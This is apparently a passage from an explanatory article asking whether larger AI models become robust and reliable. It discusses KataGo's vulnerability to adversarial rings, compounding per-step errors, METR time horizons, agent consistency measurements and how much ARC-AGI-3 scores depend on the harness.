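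A shortage of parameters is still an unlikely explanation for the basic failure. Networks of about the original size learned to beat any one adversary they trained against, so they had enough parameters for the necessary judgement, but they failed to apply it to rings of another shape. A shortage of layers is also unlikely to be the cause, because 80 layers of 3 × 3 filters can pass information across a 19-point board four times.

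Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo wrongly evaluates its rings as safe because it learns through self-play, in games against itself. An opponent that makes the same mistake will not try to capture the rings, so the mistake goes uncorrected through millions of games. A larger network trained in the same way would encounter the same kinds of game. It might generalize better from the few rings in those games, as the larger Pythia models did when an attack moved within a text, but that would have to be tested.

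A Go program can be highly skilled without being robust. KataGo plays better than any human on average but worse than an amateur in one kind of position. This is evidence against the view that systems automatically become robust once they are capable enough. It is weaker evidence against the necessity claim, since a network with ten billion parameters, which nobody has yet trained and attacked, might resist every attack that KataGo couldn't.

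### Errors that multiply

KataGo's failures come from an opponent. Language models that work on long tasks can also fail with no opponent at all, simply because there are many chances to make a mistake. Yann LeCun is associated with a simple version of this argument. If a model makes a fatal error with probability e at each step, it completes n steps with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. By this argument, a model that writes one token after another must eventually go wrong, and making it larger only delays the failure.

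The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If the model corrects half its errors, the effective error rate is 0.5% per step, and it completes the 100-step task 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61% of the time.

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

If a check catches a fixed share of errors, the success rate still falls exponentially with the length of the task. But a later check may catch an error that an earlier one missed. If five later checks each catch half of the remaining errors, only one in 32 survives, and the 100-step task succeeds about 97% of the time. A programmer or agent that runs the tests after every change gets this kind of protection, but an agent that has already sent money to the wrong account does not.

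Whether errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose a model attempts 100-step tasks and gets 99% of all steps right. If its errors all fall in one task out of a hundred, which it doesn't understand at all, it completes 99% of the tasks. If every task contains exactly one error, it completes none. The same error rate per step is therefore compatible with task success rates from 0% to 99%.

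Taken literally, with each token as a step, the argument also conflicts with what models already do. To have a 50% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a fatal error, a model must make such an error on fewer than about one in 14,000 tokens. Reasoning models often write that much and reach the right answer, so either their errors are extremely rare or they recover from most of them.

Parameter count affects the formula only by changing the error rate. Enlarging a model so that it makes half as many errors helps exactly as much as keeping it the same size and having it catch half of its errors. The experiments with planted arithmetic errors suggest that larger models are also better at catching errors, at least up to about 100 billion parameters.

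### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Measurements of how success falls with task length offer a rough test of the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* evaluates models on more than a hundred software tasks, with each task's length measured by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it is expected to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

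METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR has too few long tasks to reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

If the model made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1 times its 80% horizon of about 3 hours, or between 9 and 10 hours. The measured ratio is more than five, so the model does better on very long tasks than a constant error rate would predict from its results at 3 hours.

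Recovery from mistakes could produce this pattern, but so could a mixture of tasks. If a model nearly always solves some kinds of task and nearly always fails others, its failures depend more on the kind of task than on the task's length, and its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The test also treats an hour of human work as a fixed number of steps for the model, which is only roughly true.

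The large gap between the two horizons is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability. Extending the curve implied by the two figures gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. This is a long extrapolation and could easily be wrong, but a model that can sometimes do two days' work may still fail one time in a hundred on a very short task.

### Whether agents became more consistent

A 50% success rate can mean that a model always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. A user can work around the first model's failures by giving it only the tasks it solves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), a Princeton study, measured this difference for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. The models acted as agents, using tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks.

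The researchers used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Where a model's settings allowed it, they turned off the randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the company's servers. If p is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall consistency is the average across tasks.

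Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each task in four runs out of five has a consistency of 0.6² = 0.36. On a random task, the first agent has an 80% chance of succeeding five times in a row, while the second has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency did not rise as fast as capability. It was still low for every model and had not reliably improved even in the newest ones. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. That score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

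However, the consistency measure makes progress look slower than it was, because it scores constant failure the same as constant success. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 90%, its score would be 0.64 both before and after, and zero when the rate was 50%. Low scores among the newest models are still informative, because a model that succeeds on most tasks can score badly only if many of its failures are on tasks it sometimes completes.

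Other parts of reliability improved unevenly. Recent models predicted their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which attempts had failed. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of their data, but many did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded without changing the meaning. This pattern is odd if fragility comes from a general lack of capacity, because a broken tool seems harder to handle than a new phrasing.

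Larger models did better on robustness and calibration, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more between runs. Small models may also score well partly because they fail more tasks every time, which counts as consistency.

"Larger" here means a more expensive model in a company's range, such as Claude Opus compared with Claude Haiku. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts of these models, so the results, like METR's horizons, can show trends over model generations but not the effect of parameter count.

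### One model, two scores

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that shows the model the state of a task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026 the organization ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both tests used the same model, so its parameter count can't explain the difference.

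The harnesses differed in what they let the model keep between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. With the standard harness, the model had to work out again anything it had not written down.

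In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

Better memory made up for less reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort with the standard harness. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. Longer reasoning can protect a model from attacks, but in these games it helped much less than remembering earlier reasoning.

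Neither score measures robustness to altered inputs, and the standard harness is the fairer basis for comparing models from different companies. TNW also warns against a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. When both use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but without the models' sizes, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it, if any, came from added parameters.
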